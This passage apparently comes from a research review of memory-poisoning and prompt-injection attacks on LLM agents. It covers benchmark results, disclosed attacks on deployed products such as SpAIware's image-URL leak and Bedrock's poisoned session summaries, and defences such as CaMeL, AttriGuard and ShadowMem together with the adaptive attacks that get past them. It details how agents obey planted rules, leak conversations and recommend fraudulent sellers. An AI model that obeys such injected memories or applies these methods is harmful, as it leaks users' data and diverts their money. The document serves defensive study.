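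How consistently the attack affected later tasks in Letta depended on when it arrived. When the researchers moved the optimised text from the first session of a single-domain series to the middle, the share of later tasks affected fell from 46.3% to 6.7% in Letta. In A-MEM it fell only from 44.0% to 31.9%, and in Mem0 it rose slightly. With about 50 conversations already in memory, Letta returned injected content in only 8% of tasks, and the agent never acted on it. The researchers think existing entries influence what Letta promotes to its core memory. An attacker may be able to control a new Letta installation for a long time but have no effect on one that already has many conversations in memory.

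In the fuller memories, no system had more than 5.3% of later tasks affected. Real agents that have been in service for months would often hold more than 50 conversations, so the low figures are probably closer to ordinary use than the high ones. The risk is higher over a whole run, and an attacker who wants one payment or one confidential file needs to succeed only once. The mixed series have about 21 later tasks on average, and with Memora, 45% of the runs that began with a full memory had at least one affected task.

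### A wrong decision in finished work

An owner is more likely to notice an attack if it disrupts the agent's work. In MemoryDojo's mixed series, poisoning reduced the agent's success on the user's tasks only slightly. It had a clearer effect on memory, as agents with A-MEM, Graphiti or Mem0 became worse at answering a question about the earlier conversations.

*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) scores each case on both the attacker's success and the quality of the agent's work. In its opening example, an expense record names one company as the recipient of a reimbursement. An imported note tells the agent to use another company in future summaries, and the agent saves this as a default. The researchers then remove the note and start a new session, in which the user asks for a routine expense summary. The agent produces a complete summary with the wrong recipient.

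The benchmark has 288 cases, of which 192 are indirect injections. It tests OpenClaw and Claude Code, each with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and runs every case three times. For the second session, GPT-5 judges whether the agent adopted the attacker's choice, whether it failed to complete the user's task apart from that choice, and whether it behaved abnormally, for example by looping or contradicting itself.

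When the agent had retained an indirect injection, it adopted the attacker's choice in 75.0% and 76.4% of cases in the two combinations using OpenClaw, and in 62.5% and 59.4% in the two using Claude Code. Averaged over all four, the agent adopted the choice, finished the user's task and showed no other anomaly in 55.7% of cases. That is roughly four in five of the successful attacks, given the average adoption rate of 68.3%.

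These rates cover only cases in which the rule was in the agent's saved state. The agents retained it after 75–92% of exposures, so the attacker's choice appeared after about 50–63% of all exposures. That range is probably too high for everyday use, because the task in the first session asked the agent to adopt a workflow convention, and the researchers gave the agent one follow-up prompt if it had not saved the rule. An owner who only asks for her billing mail doesn't ask the agent to adopt a convention. In a separate set of ranking tasks with a single exposure and no follow-up, Claude Code retained the rule in 50% of cases with GPT-5 and 40% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

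In the main study, Claude Code also kept other product state between sessions, so its results are not purely an effect of memory. The later experiments carried over only the agent's own memory files. In one of these, Claude Code ran Claude Haiku 5.5, and the injection was in an image on a sandboxed web page. The agent adopted the attacker's choice in 40% of cases, compared with 2.5% when the image was clean. This is good evidence that the injected content caused the wrong decisions, although the experiment tested only one model on controlled pages.

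Some objectives disturbed the agent's work much more than others. When the attacker's objective was to set the value of a protected setting in a maintenance plan, that value appeared in about 85% of eligible cases, and in 83% the agent also finished its task without an anomaly. When the objective was a wasteful retry budget, the agent adopted it only 35% of the time, and 31% of cases showed an anomaly. A single changed value fits easily into a normal plan, so an owner who looks for erratic behaviour would miss the attack that worked most often.

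### Gaps between harmful sessions

A stored rule may also have no effect in some sessions where it could apply. Wang and colleagues tested Claude Code after zero, two and four unrelated sessions, using copies of the same memory at each stage. With GPT-5, the agent adopted the attacker's choice in 35% of 120 cases with no sessions in between, 32.5% after two and 30% after four. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rates were 25%, 22.5% and 20%.

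The small decline is the net result of changes in both directions. On each model, nine cases that showed the attacker's choice at the start no longer showed it after four sessions, while three that had not shown it at the start did. A test right after the exposure would have found no effect in those three cases.

A study of 2,614 simulated attack trajectories also found delayed effects. One of its two researchers, a computer scientist at the University of Regina, describes four kinds of memory attack in an article in Stuff: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. Agents under backdoor triggering or slow drift could appear normal in tests that judged each step separately, and the effects appeared only in later interactions. Some attacks made behaviour look more suspicious at one stage and less so at the next. The article supports testing agents over many sessions,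 but it gives no success rates or test details, so it does not show how often delayed attacks work.

An agent with a fixed rule could also produce a gap, because search results differ from one request to the next and models do not respond identically each time. A gap therefore does not imply that the agent is waiting for a good moment.

### A repeated rule or a pursued objective

Nearly all of this evidence fits a standing rule. MemoryDojo counts a later session as affected if the agent performs the fixed action, such as the $10 transfer, even if it does not plan, overcome an obstacle or neglect the user's task to do so. Making the same small payment session after session also points to a rule. An agent whose objective was for the account to receive $10 would be finished after one transfer, and one whose objective was to enrich the attacker might send more than $10. MemoryDojo's scoring could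 not show the more ambitious behaviour, though, because it checks only for the specified action.

Each MemHarmBench case tests a single decision, and the attacker supplies the value in advance. Its "preference manipulation" attacks succeeded in 53% of cases where the agent had retained the rule. XSPI-Bench's preference attacks rarely succeeded, measured over all cases. The two rates have different denominators, and the content stored in memory also differs. MemHarmBench's rule names the option to put first, so the agent can follow it without coming to regard that option as better.

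One of MemHarmBench's smaller experiments comes closer to testing whether a stored instruction can replace the user's task. The user wanted a ranking of options. In one condition, the stored instruction was to put the attacker's option first, and in another it was to produce an unrelated summary instead. OpenClaw followed the first instruction in 45% of 120 cases and the second in 5%. Claude Code followed them in 35% and 2.5% of cases.

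The agents saved the order to write a summary much less often than the ranking rule, which explains part of the difference. Even when they saved it, OpenClaw followed it in only 6 of 24 cases and Claude Code in 3 of 18, compared with 75% and 70% for the ranking rule. These numbers are small, and the two conditions have different measures of success, but the results suggest that a stored instruction works best when it changes a detail of the user's task and rarely replaces the task altogether.

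Following a stored rule can take some interpretation by the agent, if only to decide whether the rule applies. Wang and colleagues added a field to some injected rules that limited them to a different record from the one in the later task. When the agents had retained such a rule, they still applied it to the wrong record in 63% of cases with GPT-5 and 67% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In some GPT-5 runs, the agent reconciled the mismatch and put the attacker's setting in an otherwise complete plan.

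The most purposeful behaviour appears in a Zombie Agents case study of a shopping agent. After one visit to a coupon site, the agent orders running shoes from a fraudulent shop instead of the user's preferred seller and justifies the choice with invented reviews. If the attacker had not asked for the reviews, the agent would have devised its own way to serve the attacker. But Yang and colleagues present the case only qualitatively, without reporting how often it happened. Their measured attacks use fixed actions in every round, including the return visit that renews the text. The renewal serves the attacker's long-term interest, but the attacker planned it and the agent only carries it out.

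To show that memory can carry an objective, a tester would have to store an aim without the action that achieves it, for example that the supplier should always know what the firm's clients owe. The tester could then repeat the obstacle test over several sessions, blocking a different route in each. If the assistant kept finding ways to inform the supplier, and nobody had written those ways into its memory, it would be pursuing the attacker's objective across sessions.

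## Attacks on deployed products

To attack a deployed product, an attacker has to get a user's agent to read a page containing the injection, and then depends on what the product saves and which tools it allows. In a benchmark, the designers choose the agent, its memory and the later requests. Security researchers have made such attacks work on deployed products, and businesses have tried a milder version on potential customers. There is much less evidence of criminals doing the same.

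### Spyware in ChatGPT's memory

An early case is SpAIware, an attack on ChatGPT that the security researcher Johann Rehberger disclosed in September 2024. It relied on ChatGPT's memory, which OpenAI had recently added, and on the Mac app's ability to display images from outside servers. To fetch an image, an app sends the server the image's address, which can contain other text, including whatever the user has just typed.

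Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, a post on Rehberger's blog, describes these steps:

1. The user has ChatGPT analyse an untrusted document or visit an untrusted website.
2. Instructions in that material make ChatGPT save a memory, which is in effect a standing rule to send the user's chats to the attacker.
3. In each later conversation, the memory returns to the context, and ChatGPT adds invisible images to its replies. Their addresses contain the user's messages and ChatGPT's answers.
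4. The attacker's server records the addresses.

The attack needed one use of the memory tool to plant the rule and one image for each later leak. The rule would keep working until the user deleted the memory or OpenAI blocked the channel used to leak the data.

Rehberger reported the image leak in April 2023, and OpenAI introduced a check on outside addresses that December, but only in the web version of ChatGPT. The Mac and Android apps later shipped without it. In May 2024, he reported that a web page could plant false memories, and OpenAI closed the report, classifying it as a model safety issue rather than a security issue. He submitted the full attack in June, and OpenAI fixed the Mac app in September. The fix stopped the leak through images, but a web page could still get ChatGPT to store any memory the attacker wanted.

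A spyware memory saved before the fix would therefore have stayed in place, but its route for sending messages out would have been closed. The fix created a natural version of the obstacle test. An agent pursuing the attacker's objective might have looked for another way to deliver the messages, but Embrace The Red does not report this happening.

Rehberger's *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a more flexible version of the attack, which alters the memory stored for a user so that ChatGPT keeps contacting a central server for new instructions (known in computer security as command and control). The attacker can then change the task at any time without altering the memory again. This makes the attack more dangerous, but it is weaker evidence of a replaced goal, because the attacker does the planning and the memory only keeps ChatGPT checking for instructions.

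Similar attacks have worked on other products. In 2025, Rehberger demonstrated persistent data theft on the coding agent Windsurf. Embrace The Red's *Windsurf* omits some details because the flaws that let data out were still unfixed. He notes that this type of attack can also send an agent new instructions to use its other tools, which matters more for a coding agent than for a chatbot. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents' memory, cites a later paper on SpAIware by Manuel Herrador and Rehberger, and a February 2025 news report of an injection that corrupted the long-term memory of Google's Gemini.

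### A poisoned summary on Amazon Bedrock

SpAIware needed ChatGPT to use its memory tool. Some products automatically save a summary of every session, so an attacker only has to influence the summary. *When AI Remembers Too Much*, published in October 2025 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrates this. Unit 42's Royce Lu and Jay Chen used Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents, to build a travel assistant that could book, look up and cancel trips and read web pages. At the end of each session, Bedrock has a language model summarise the user's goals and the assistant's actions. It then adds the summary to the system instructions of later sessions, and developers can keep it for up to a year.

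The attacker had to persuade the victim to give the assistant a link. The linked page was a guide to national parks, with hidden text below it. The hidden text was written for the summariser, not the assistant, so the assistant answered the victim's question about parks normally. When the session ended, the summariser received the whole conversation, including the web page, as one block of text between written markers. The hidden text imitated those markers, which made part of it look like the summariser's own instructions. Dabirsiaghi found the same weakness in coding agents that flatten their history before summarising it. Amazon's default prompt also told the summariser never to forget any detail of the conversation, which probably made the attack easier.

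The summary recorded the attacker's instruction under an invented heading about validation. When the victim returned several days later to book a trip, the assistant included the attacker's step in its plan, made the booking, and used its tool for reading web pages to send the booking details to the attacker's server. The victim saw only a normal confirmation. Lu and Chen describe the attack as stealing the victim's conversation history, but the session they published shows a single web request containing one booking.

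Amazon's default prompt may help explain why the assistant complied. It instructs the model to plan its steps before acting, to follow the plan, and to keep to its instructions even when a user asks for something malicious. The poisoned summary is placed among those instructions, so a rule meant to protect the system prompt from the user also protects the attacker's text.

The demonstration used the default prompts and Amazon's Nova Premier model, without Bedrock's optional Guardrails, a filter that can block prompt attacks. Each user had a separate memory, so the attack affected only the person who supplied the link. Unit 42 does not consider the result a vulnerability in Bedrock, and Amazon says its built-in protections stop this particular attack. If so, a real assistant's exposure would depend on whether its developer had turned them on. Lu and Chen describe one worked case and report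 no success rate.

In August 2026, the security company Forcepoint demonstrated an attack that planted a false fact instead of a rule. According to IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?*, a travel assistant read a web page whose hidden text promoted a fake travel provider. A separate program had extracted both the hidden and visible text, so the model could not tell which words a human would have seen. The assistant stored the provider as a useful fact and later recommended it. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* gives an illustrative scenario in which a user gets the bad advice a month after the assistant read the page.

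### Buttons that write to a customer's assistant

In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported that companies were trying to plant recommendations in people's AI assistants, a practice it calls AI recommendation poisoning. A website offers a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in. The request is for a summary of the page, but it also includes an instruction to remember the company as, for example, a trusted source.

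Microsoft's researchers looked at links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind. They came from 31 real companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services, and one of the companies was a security vendor. Some prompts tried to put whole passages of marketing copy into memory. Free tools make the buttons easy to add, and their makers advertise them as a way to get a site cited more often in AI answers.

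Unlike the supplier's email, these instructions arrive in the user's own message, because clicking the link puts them there. Even an assistant that ranked its sources perfectly would therefore give them the user's authority.

Microsoft counted attempts, and its report does not establish how many real assistants saved a note, loaded it again or acted on it. In Microsoft's own demonstration with a fictional website, an assistant did save the site as a trusted source. Microsoft also notes that results varied between assistants and over time, and that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour previously reported in its own assistant, Copilot. A saved note could stay until the user found and deleted it.

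Whether a note resembles a fact or a preference may matter a good deal. In XSPI-Bench, planted facts took effect far more often than planted preferences. The businesses tried both notes that a company is a trusted source, which resemble facts, and notes to recommend it first, which are closer to preferences. It would be useful to know which worked.

Microsoft's examples of serious harm are hypothetical, such as a finance chief who commits millions to a cloud supplier on an assistant's biased advice. Microsoft is also concerned that many of these websites have comment sections, and an assistant that treats the whole site as authoritative might give more weight to strangers' comments there. A company trying only to advertise could therefore expose its customers to an unknown attacker.

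### TrapDoor and ordinary malware

TrapDoor was a campaign to steal credentials from software developers. The Hacker News (2026), drawing on work by the security company Socket, reports more than 34 malicious packages in over 384 versions. The attackers published them on npm, PyPI and Crates.io, public registries from which programmers install JavaScript, Python and Rust code. The earliest activity dates from 22 May 2026, and a cluster of accounts then published more packages in waves.

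The packages targeted cryptocurrency and AI developers and were built to steal cryptocurrency wallets, login keys, cloud credentials and browser data. Several of the npm packages shared a program that searched the machine for credentials and checked whether any Amazon cloud or GitHub access tokens it found were valid.

That program did work that would otherwise require a competent hijacked agent, and unlike an agent, it could not lose track of the task or recognise an attack. A coding agent that installs such a package runs one command for the attacker, and the malware carries out the remaining steps. The published counts cover what the attackers uploaded, not how many developers or agents installed it.

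Malware could also exploit a coding agent's memory, because a program running on the developer's computer can often edit the project notes that an agent such as Claude Code loads. An instruction added to those notes might remain after the developer removes the malware. But an attacker who can run programs on the machine already has more control than most injections would provide. The instruction would also have come from the malware rather than from content the agent read during its ordinary work.

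### How much the agents planned

The table sets out what each attack required of an agent after the planting.

| Case | What the agent did for the attacker | What it had to work out |
|---|---|---|
| SpAIware | Added an image to its replies | Only which messages to include |
| Bedrock travel assistant | Made one web request with the booking details | Where the request fitted into the booking |
| Forcepoint's travel assistant | Recommended a planted provider | Whether the provider suited the request |
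| "Summarize with AI" buttons | No confirmed action, though the aim was a biased recommendation | How to work the company into an answer |
| TrapDoor's credential theft | At most, installed a package | Nothing, because the malware did the stealing |

None of these agents made and carried out a long plan. ChatGPT and the Bedrock assistant applied standing rules, and Forcepoint's assistant acted on false information. This is only weak evidence that longer hijackings fail on deployed products, because Rehberger and the Unit 42 researchers wanted to show that private data would leak, and that did not require many steps.

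An attack with many stages can still require very little of the agent. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) compares injection attacks to malware and divides them into seven stages: initial access, privilege escalation, reconnaissance, persistence, command and control, lateral movement to other systems, and the final action. It examines 36 studies and incidents involving products in use, and finds that attacks grew from three stages to five over about three years. The paper reports at least 21 attacks with four or more stages in its abstract, but at least 15 in its introduction.

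Stages in this scheme differ from steps in an agent's plan. SpAIware with a command server plausibly covers four stages (access, persistence, command and control, and theft), but ChatGPT only has to save a note, fetch instructions and send messages. Reconnaissance would probably require the most initiative from the model. Brodt and colleagues place it after the attacker has gained access, when the injected prompt directs the model to find out what it can reach.

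### How common such attacks are

In November 2026, David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT company Conscia, said that attackers do not yet use memory poisoning broadly and that most examples come from researchers (O'Flaherty, 2026, *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*). Similarly, the successful attacks that TechRadar lists, on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot, are demonstrations. TechRadar also cites a January 2026 paper that attributes the high success rates of MINJA, an attack made through ordinary requests, to idealised conditions.

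Microsoft's report is the best evidence against Kasabji's view, because the 31 companies were not researchers and they aimed their buttons at real people's assistants. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals are also developing injection tools to target AI agents. This does not show that criminals have used the tools, and an indirect injection need not involve memory. The 2026 incidents in which AI laboratories' own agents attacked outside systems are evidence for this mechanism only if the published reports name an injected instruction.

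Known attacks may be scarce partly because an attack that spans several sessions is hard to trace. If investigators had a 1% chance of tracing each successful attack, there would be a 37% chance that they had traced none of a hundred. Some searches also miss whole classes of attack. The searches that Microsoft recommends to security teams look for links to AI assistants with words such as "remember" in the prompt. They would catch a marketing button but not an instruction hidden in a web page, which is how both SpAIware and the Bedrock attack began.

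Criminals may also have little reason to attack an agent's memory when more direct methods work. Code like TrapDoor's can start stealing as soon as it runs, whereas a poisoned note has to stay in memory, be retrieved in a later session and get the model to follow it. Memory is more useful against someone like the owner of the invoicing firm, who would never install a software package but lets an assistant read her mail.

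## Which defences protect the goal

A defence can act when hostile text arrives, when the agent plans, when it calls a tool, or when it saves something for later. Most published results count single attacker actions, but the designs differ widely in how much an attacker can do once a defence has failed. If a supplier's email gets past a filter, it might misdirect one of the invoicing firm's invoices, or it might leave a rule that the owner's assistant follows every month.

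### Filters, training and steering

The first chance to stop an injection comes before the agent acts on it. Detectors scan tool results for attacks, and training teaches the model to follow the instruction hierarchy.

Both defences work well against familiar attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that attackers can bypass defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections by adapting to them. One of these researchers and his colleagues have since used a version of the same method against newer defences. A program keeps a varied collection of attack texts, a language model rewrites the promising ones, and each new text is scored by how the defended agent reacts to it. The attacker had up to 200 tries at each of 61 AgentDojo cases.

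| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with it | Success of known attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard, a trained detector (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 57.6% → 34.8% | 4.9% | 52.5% |
| PromptArmor, a language model used as a detector (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 57.6% → 54.3% | 0% | 29.5% |
| Meta SecAlign, a training method (Llama 3.3 70B) | 59.8% → 78.3% | 1.6% | 24.6% |

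Meta SecAlign's gain on ordinary tasks seems to come mostly from fewer malformed tool calls, since the untrained model often made errors such as leaving out a bracket. Two earlier training methods, StruQ and SecAlign, stopped every known attack on a smaller Llama model, but the share of tasks it completed fell from 35.3% to 17.6% with StruQ and 23.5% with SecAlign.

Activation steering changes how the model processes outside text. Russinovich turned the direction associated with following embedded instructions into a defence, CounterSteer, which subtracts that direction at every token of every tool result. If *h* is the activation at a token, *d* the direction, σ the usual spread of activations along it and α the chosen strength, the new activation is

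h′ = ‖h‖ · (h − ασd) / ‖h − ασd‖.

The scaling keeps the activation's length the same. The edit is always on, so an attacker has no detector to fool, but applying it requires access to the model's internals.

On five open models, CounterSteer cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 10–49% to 0.6–7.9%, and the models kept 93–100% of their usefulness on ordinary tasks. On two models, it cut an adaptive attacker's success rate from 67% and 73% to 17.5% and 18.8%, respectively. It was less effective against attacks that changed arguments, resisting only 13 of 18, which fits the finding that the model decides whether to follow such an attack while writing the argument.

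If the supplier's paragraph gets past any of these defences, nothing later in the session stops the assistant from putting the outside address in its plan, acting on it and saving it. CounterSteer also edits only tool results, so it would not change a saved rule that comes back in the system prompt.

### A plan written in advance

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. *CaMeLoT* (2026), one of its successors, describes the parts. They would handle the month's invoices like this:

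1. The owner's request goes to a planning model that has seen none of the mail. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python, which lists the billing mail, takes any changed details from each client's message, corrects the drafts and sends each invoice to its client.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. Where the program needs something from free text, the interpreter hands the message to a second, quarantined model. This model reads the supplier's paragraph, but it can only return a value, such as an address.
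4. The interpreter stores the value with labels that record where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

Even if the supplier's paragraph completely deceived the quarantined model, it could not add a step to the program. At most, a false value could change which branch runs, if the planner wrote more than one. CaMeL's guarantee therefore covers the agent's choice of actions, and it holds only if the planner's own inputs are trustworthy. Under that condition it rules out goal substitution, because an agent with a replaced goal has to choose new steps to suit the attacker, and CaMeL's planner writes the steps before any model reads the attacker's text.

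An attacker can still change the values used in those steps. For example, an attacker could pose as a client and give a new billing address. The program has a line for such changes, so the invoice goes to the attacker in a step that the owner wanted. CaMeL's labels show that the address came from an email, and a policy could block sending anything there. But real clients also move, so the policy would have to allow some changes or require the owner's approval for each one.

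In two comparisons, no attack succeeded against CaMeL, but the agent completed far fewer ordinary tasks. He and colleagues measured a fall in task completion from 57.6% to 38.0% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the average task took 165 seconds with CaMeL instead of 11. Wen and colleagues measured a fall from 63.5% to 30.0% on GPT-4o-mini. Both papers propose rival defences, so their researchers had little reason to optimise CaMeL. The drop in completed tasks also depends on how often the agent meets hostile text. Under attack, the Gemini agent finished the user's task about as often with CaMeL (42.5%) as without any defence (42.7%), because injections disrupted the undefended agent's work.

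A fixed plan works poorly for open-ended jobs. If the owner asks her assistant to find out why a client hasn't paid and fix it, the next step depends on the client's messages. The assistant might need to correct an invoice, resend it or look for a missing order number. A planner that cannot read the mail has to anticipate all of these possibilities. Letting it read the results and plan again would solve this problem, but the attacker's text could then influence the plan again.

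Some later work makes the plan stricter. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that even restricted Python has features, such as dynamic typing, that make a program's flow of information hard to verify before it runs. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, to check plans in advance. It also covers "liveness", meaning that something required eventually happens. For the invoice assistant, a liveness rule might be that every client eventually gets an invoice, so the check would catch neglect of the owner's task as well as forbidden actions.

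IPIGuard, a looser planning defence, works out the tool calls beforehand but lets the agent freely use tools that read data during the task. In the tests by He and colleagues, the Gemini agent completed 73.9% of ordinary tasks with IPIGuard, more than it did with no defence, but 3.4% of attacks succeeded.

### Testing what caused an action

AttriGuard, the defence built on the rerun test by He and colleagues, lets the agent plan as it goes and checks each tool call before it runs. If the invoice assistant is about to send a client's invoice with the outside address in the copy field, AttriGuard checks that call before the email is sent.

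1. AttriGuard builds a second version of the working context, with the same request from the owner and the same earlier actions but with rewritten tool results. A language model turns code-like structures into prose and direct commands into reports of what the text says. A stricter setting also weakens any reasons the text gives for acting.
2. The assistant's model proposes its next step again, from this second context.
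3. If the same call appears with the same arguments, it goes ahead. If the tool matches but the arguments differ, as they would if the copy field were now empty, another model judges whether the original call fits the owner's request.
4. A call that fails returns an empty result and a warning, and the assistant carries on with its work.

The quantity behind this test is the effect of outside text on the chance of a call *c*,

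CE(c) = log p(c) − log p₀(c),

where *p* is the probability of the call given the full text and *p₀* is its probability once the text can inform the agent but no longer steer it. If the assistant would add the outside address 90% of the time with the full text and 1% without its commands, the effect is ln 90, or about 4.5. If it would send the invoice to the client 95% and 90% of the time, the effect is only about 0.05. Commercial models don't reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard relies on one rerun as a rough estimate.

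Four types of known attack all failed against the defence on AgentDojo, with each of four models. With the defence, the Gemini agent completed more ordinary tasks (67.4%, up from 57.6%) and the Llama 3.3 agent somewhat fewer (54.3%, down from 59.8%). Both took about three times as long. The adaptive attacker succeeded in four of the 61 cases on Gemini and six on Llama. Raising its limit to 500 tries on Gemini produced no further successes.

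All of these successful attacks aimed to make the agent visit a certain website. He and colleagues explain that an agent can see such a visit as useful research for the user's task, so the injected text doesn't need to contain a command. The result therefore depends on how closely the attacker's objective resembles part of the job. An attempt to make the agent send copies to a stranger should be fairly easy to catch, but a false notice that a client has changed address should be much harder.

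MELON hides the user's request and treats a tool call as suspicious if the agent still makes it. Known attacks never succeeded against MELON on the 61 Gemini cases, but attacks adapted to MELON succeeded in 82% of them.

AttriGuard has a possible weakness in long runs. Its second context keeps the agent's earlier actions and any accompanying reasoning word for word. If the assistant has already written the outside address into its plan, the rerun still contains that plan, and a later call might pass because the plan supports it. The low success rates of adaptive attacks suggest that attackers do not easily exploit this, though AgentDojo's tasks take at most about 18 calls. Longer runs also produce more false alarms. If AttriGuard wrongly blocked 1% of legitimate calls, independently of one another, a 100-call job would have a 63% chance of at least one wrong block. He et al. suggest asking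 the user about flagged calls instead of blocking them.

### Keeping hostile text out of the working context

AgentSys, a system by Wen and colleagues, is designed to keep injected text from persisting. Before the main agent calls a tool, it must declare which fields it needs, such as a client's name and new address. A temporary worker agent reads the raw result and fills in those fields, and then the system discards the worker's context. An injected paragraph in the raw result therefore never joins the text that the main agent rereads at every step.

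Before a worker model calls a tool that changes something, a second model checks the call against the user's request and the list of earlier calls, without seeing any tool results. If the second model rejects the call, the system removes instruction-like passages from the tool result and the worker tries again, up to a fixed number of times.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, AgentSys cut the attack success rate from 30.7% to 0.8%. Ordinary performance rose slightly, from 63.5% to 64.4%, perhaps because the main agent had less irrelevant text to read. Isolation alone cut the attack success rate to 2.2%, but the agent completed fewer tasks. With AgentSys, no attack succeeded in runs of four or more tool calls, where early injections had succeeded most often against undefended agents. An attacker that revised its text after each failure succeeded 2.1% of the time overall and 6.9% of the time in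 banking.

Anything that fits in a field can still reach the main agent. A text field can hold a false address or even an instruction, and the main agent accepts any returned object that parses, even if it doesn't exactly match the declared fields. The model that checks the workers' calls does not check the main agent's, so the main agent would use a false address unchecked.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory*, add a second memory that the agent never sees. Their system, ShadowMem, uses a small language model in two roles. As memory manager *M*, it updates a short safety record *m* after each step *s*, and as judge *J* it approves or rejects the pending action *a*:

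mₜ = M(mₜ₋₁, sₜ₋₁), dₜ = J(aₜ | mₜ).

The record contains the user's original intent and any warning signs so far. For the invoice assistant, it might include the owner's request to send invoices to clients and the request for copies in a supplier's email. A rejection ends the run, and a person receives the reason.

The main test used a staged injection from AgentLAB, whose research team overlaps with ShadowMem's. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 93–98% of the time on three models. When the user's request was repeated, the success rate was still 71–93%. ShadowMem reduced it to zero and lowered success on ordinary tasks by less than three percentage points. The attack still failed when the attacker could read the safety record and the judge's reasons. Removing the note of the user's intent raised average attack success on one model from 0.7% to 7.5%, so an independent record of the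 goal provides a good part of the protection.

These results are impressive, but the test was small. The published rates are consistent with 56 cases per model and attack, and zero successes in 56 cases is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 5%. ShadowMem also trained on the same kinds of attack in the same two simulated settings. It did less well when the attacker was the user. A malicious user who could read the safety record succeeded in 25% of cases by including in the request an innocent explanation for everything the record was about to note. A poisoned rule that looks like the owner's preference might mislead ShadowMem in a similar way. Wang and colleagues exclude memory poisoning and goal drift from their scope, and the safety record starts empty in each run.

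### Controlling what the agent saves

Some of these defences should stop a rule from being saved, because saving a note is usually a tool call. Under CaMeL, a plan made from a request to send invoices would not need to include that call. AttriGuard would test whether the assistant still tried to save the rule after the rewriting. But neither defence covers a summary that the surrounding program writes by itself at the end of a session, and the attack on the Bedrock travel assistant used such a summary.

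Defences built for memory are less developed. Dash and colleagues found that injection detectors cover memory attacks only partly. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) tested system prompts that tell an assistant not to form memories from instructions in outside content. With automatically refined prompts, the attack got poison into memory 6.2% of the time on Kimi K2.6 and 0.4% of the time on DeepSeek V4, but a stronger version raised those rates to 64.6% and 21.8%. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) reports that moderation filters and memory sanitisation failed against the MINJA attack, whose requests look harmless and come with plausible reasoning.

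*When Agents Remember Too Much* describes research dedicated to such defences as limited, so the case for the measures below rests more on reasoning than on tests.

A provenance label records where a stored item came from. Labels that the model reads helped only moderately against PipePoison. Labels should work better when software enforces them, as CaMeL's policies do within a session. A note derived from the supplier's email would still be labelled with the supplier's name in every later session, and the software could let the note supply a fact but never add a recipient.

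The assistant could also ask the owner to confirm each new rule. She would probably reject a rule about sending copies to a stranger if she saw its exact wording and source. The request would have to come from the software rather than the conversation, because some memory attacks wait for the user to say something like "yes". Confirmation is less practical for facts, because an assistant may save dozens of them, yet planted facts were the attacks that carried over best in XSPI-Bench.

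Expiry limits the total harm. If rules lapse after three months unless the owner renews them, the stranger gets only three months of invoices, but the first month's may be the valuable ones. Expiry is also harder to enforce when the agent copies injected content into its own records. MemoryDojo's agents often got injected content from entries that later sessions had written, and such a copy would have a new date and seem to come from the agent. Each new entry would have to inherit the expiry date and the least trusted source of the material behind it.

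### One action, one session or every session

The last column of this table is a judgement based on how each defence works, not a measurement. The rates come from different models and attacks, so they cannot be used to rank the defences.

| Defence | Attack success, without and with it | Adaptive attacks | Ordinary tasks, without and with it | If an injection gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 16.9% → 0.5% | 29.5% | 57.6% → 54.3% | The whole session, and later ones if the agent saves a rule |
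| CounterSteer | 10–49% → 0.6–7.9% | 17.5–18.8% | Keeps 93–100% | The same |
| CaMeL | 16.9% → 0% | – | 57.6% → 38.0% | Every planned step that uses the false value |
| AttriGuard | 16.9% → 0% | 6.6% | 57.6% → 67.4% | Usually one action, unless the agent's own words carry it further |
| AgentSys | 30.7% → 0.8% | 2.1% | 63.5% → 64.4% | The rest of the session, through a returned value |
| ShadowMem | 93–98% → 0% | 0% | 62–87% → 60–87% | Usually one action, since the judge checks the next one too |

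Checking each action has an advantage against attacks that need several actions, which a single success rate doesn't show. Suppose an attacker needs five harmful calls. If a filter at entry misses 10% of attacks, all five calls go through in 10% of attacks. If a check on each call misses 10% of harmful calls independently, all five go through in only one attack in 100,000. The real advantage will be smaller because misses are not independent, as the website visits that AttriGuard missed suggest, and there is no advantage when the attacker needs only one call.

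Once a rule is in memory, the stronger designs can even help it take effect. CaMeL's planner treats its instructions as trusted. If the program around it loads stored memory into those instructions, as HERMES does, the planner will treat the rule about copies as the owner's wish and write it into the plan. The interpreter will then carry out that step every month, and nothing in the mail can interfere with it. AttriGuard would probably allow it too, since it weakens only tool results and the rule would no longer be in one. To avoid this, the program would have to treat a loaded memory as untrusted unless it could trace the memory to the owner.
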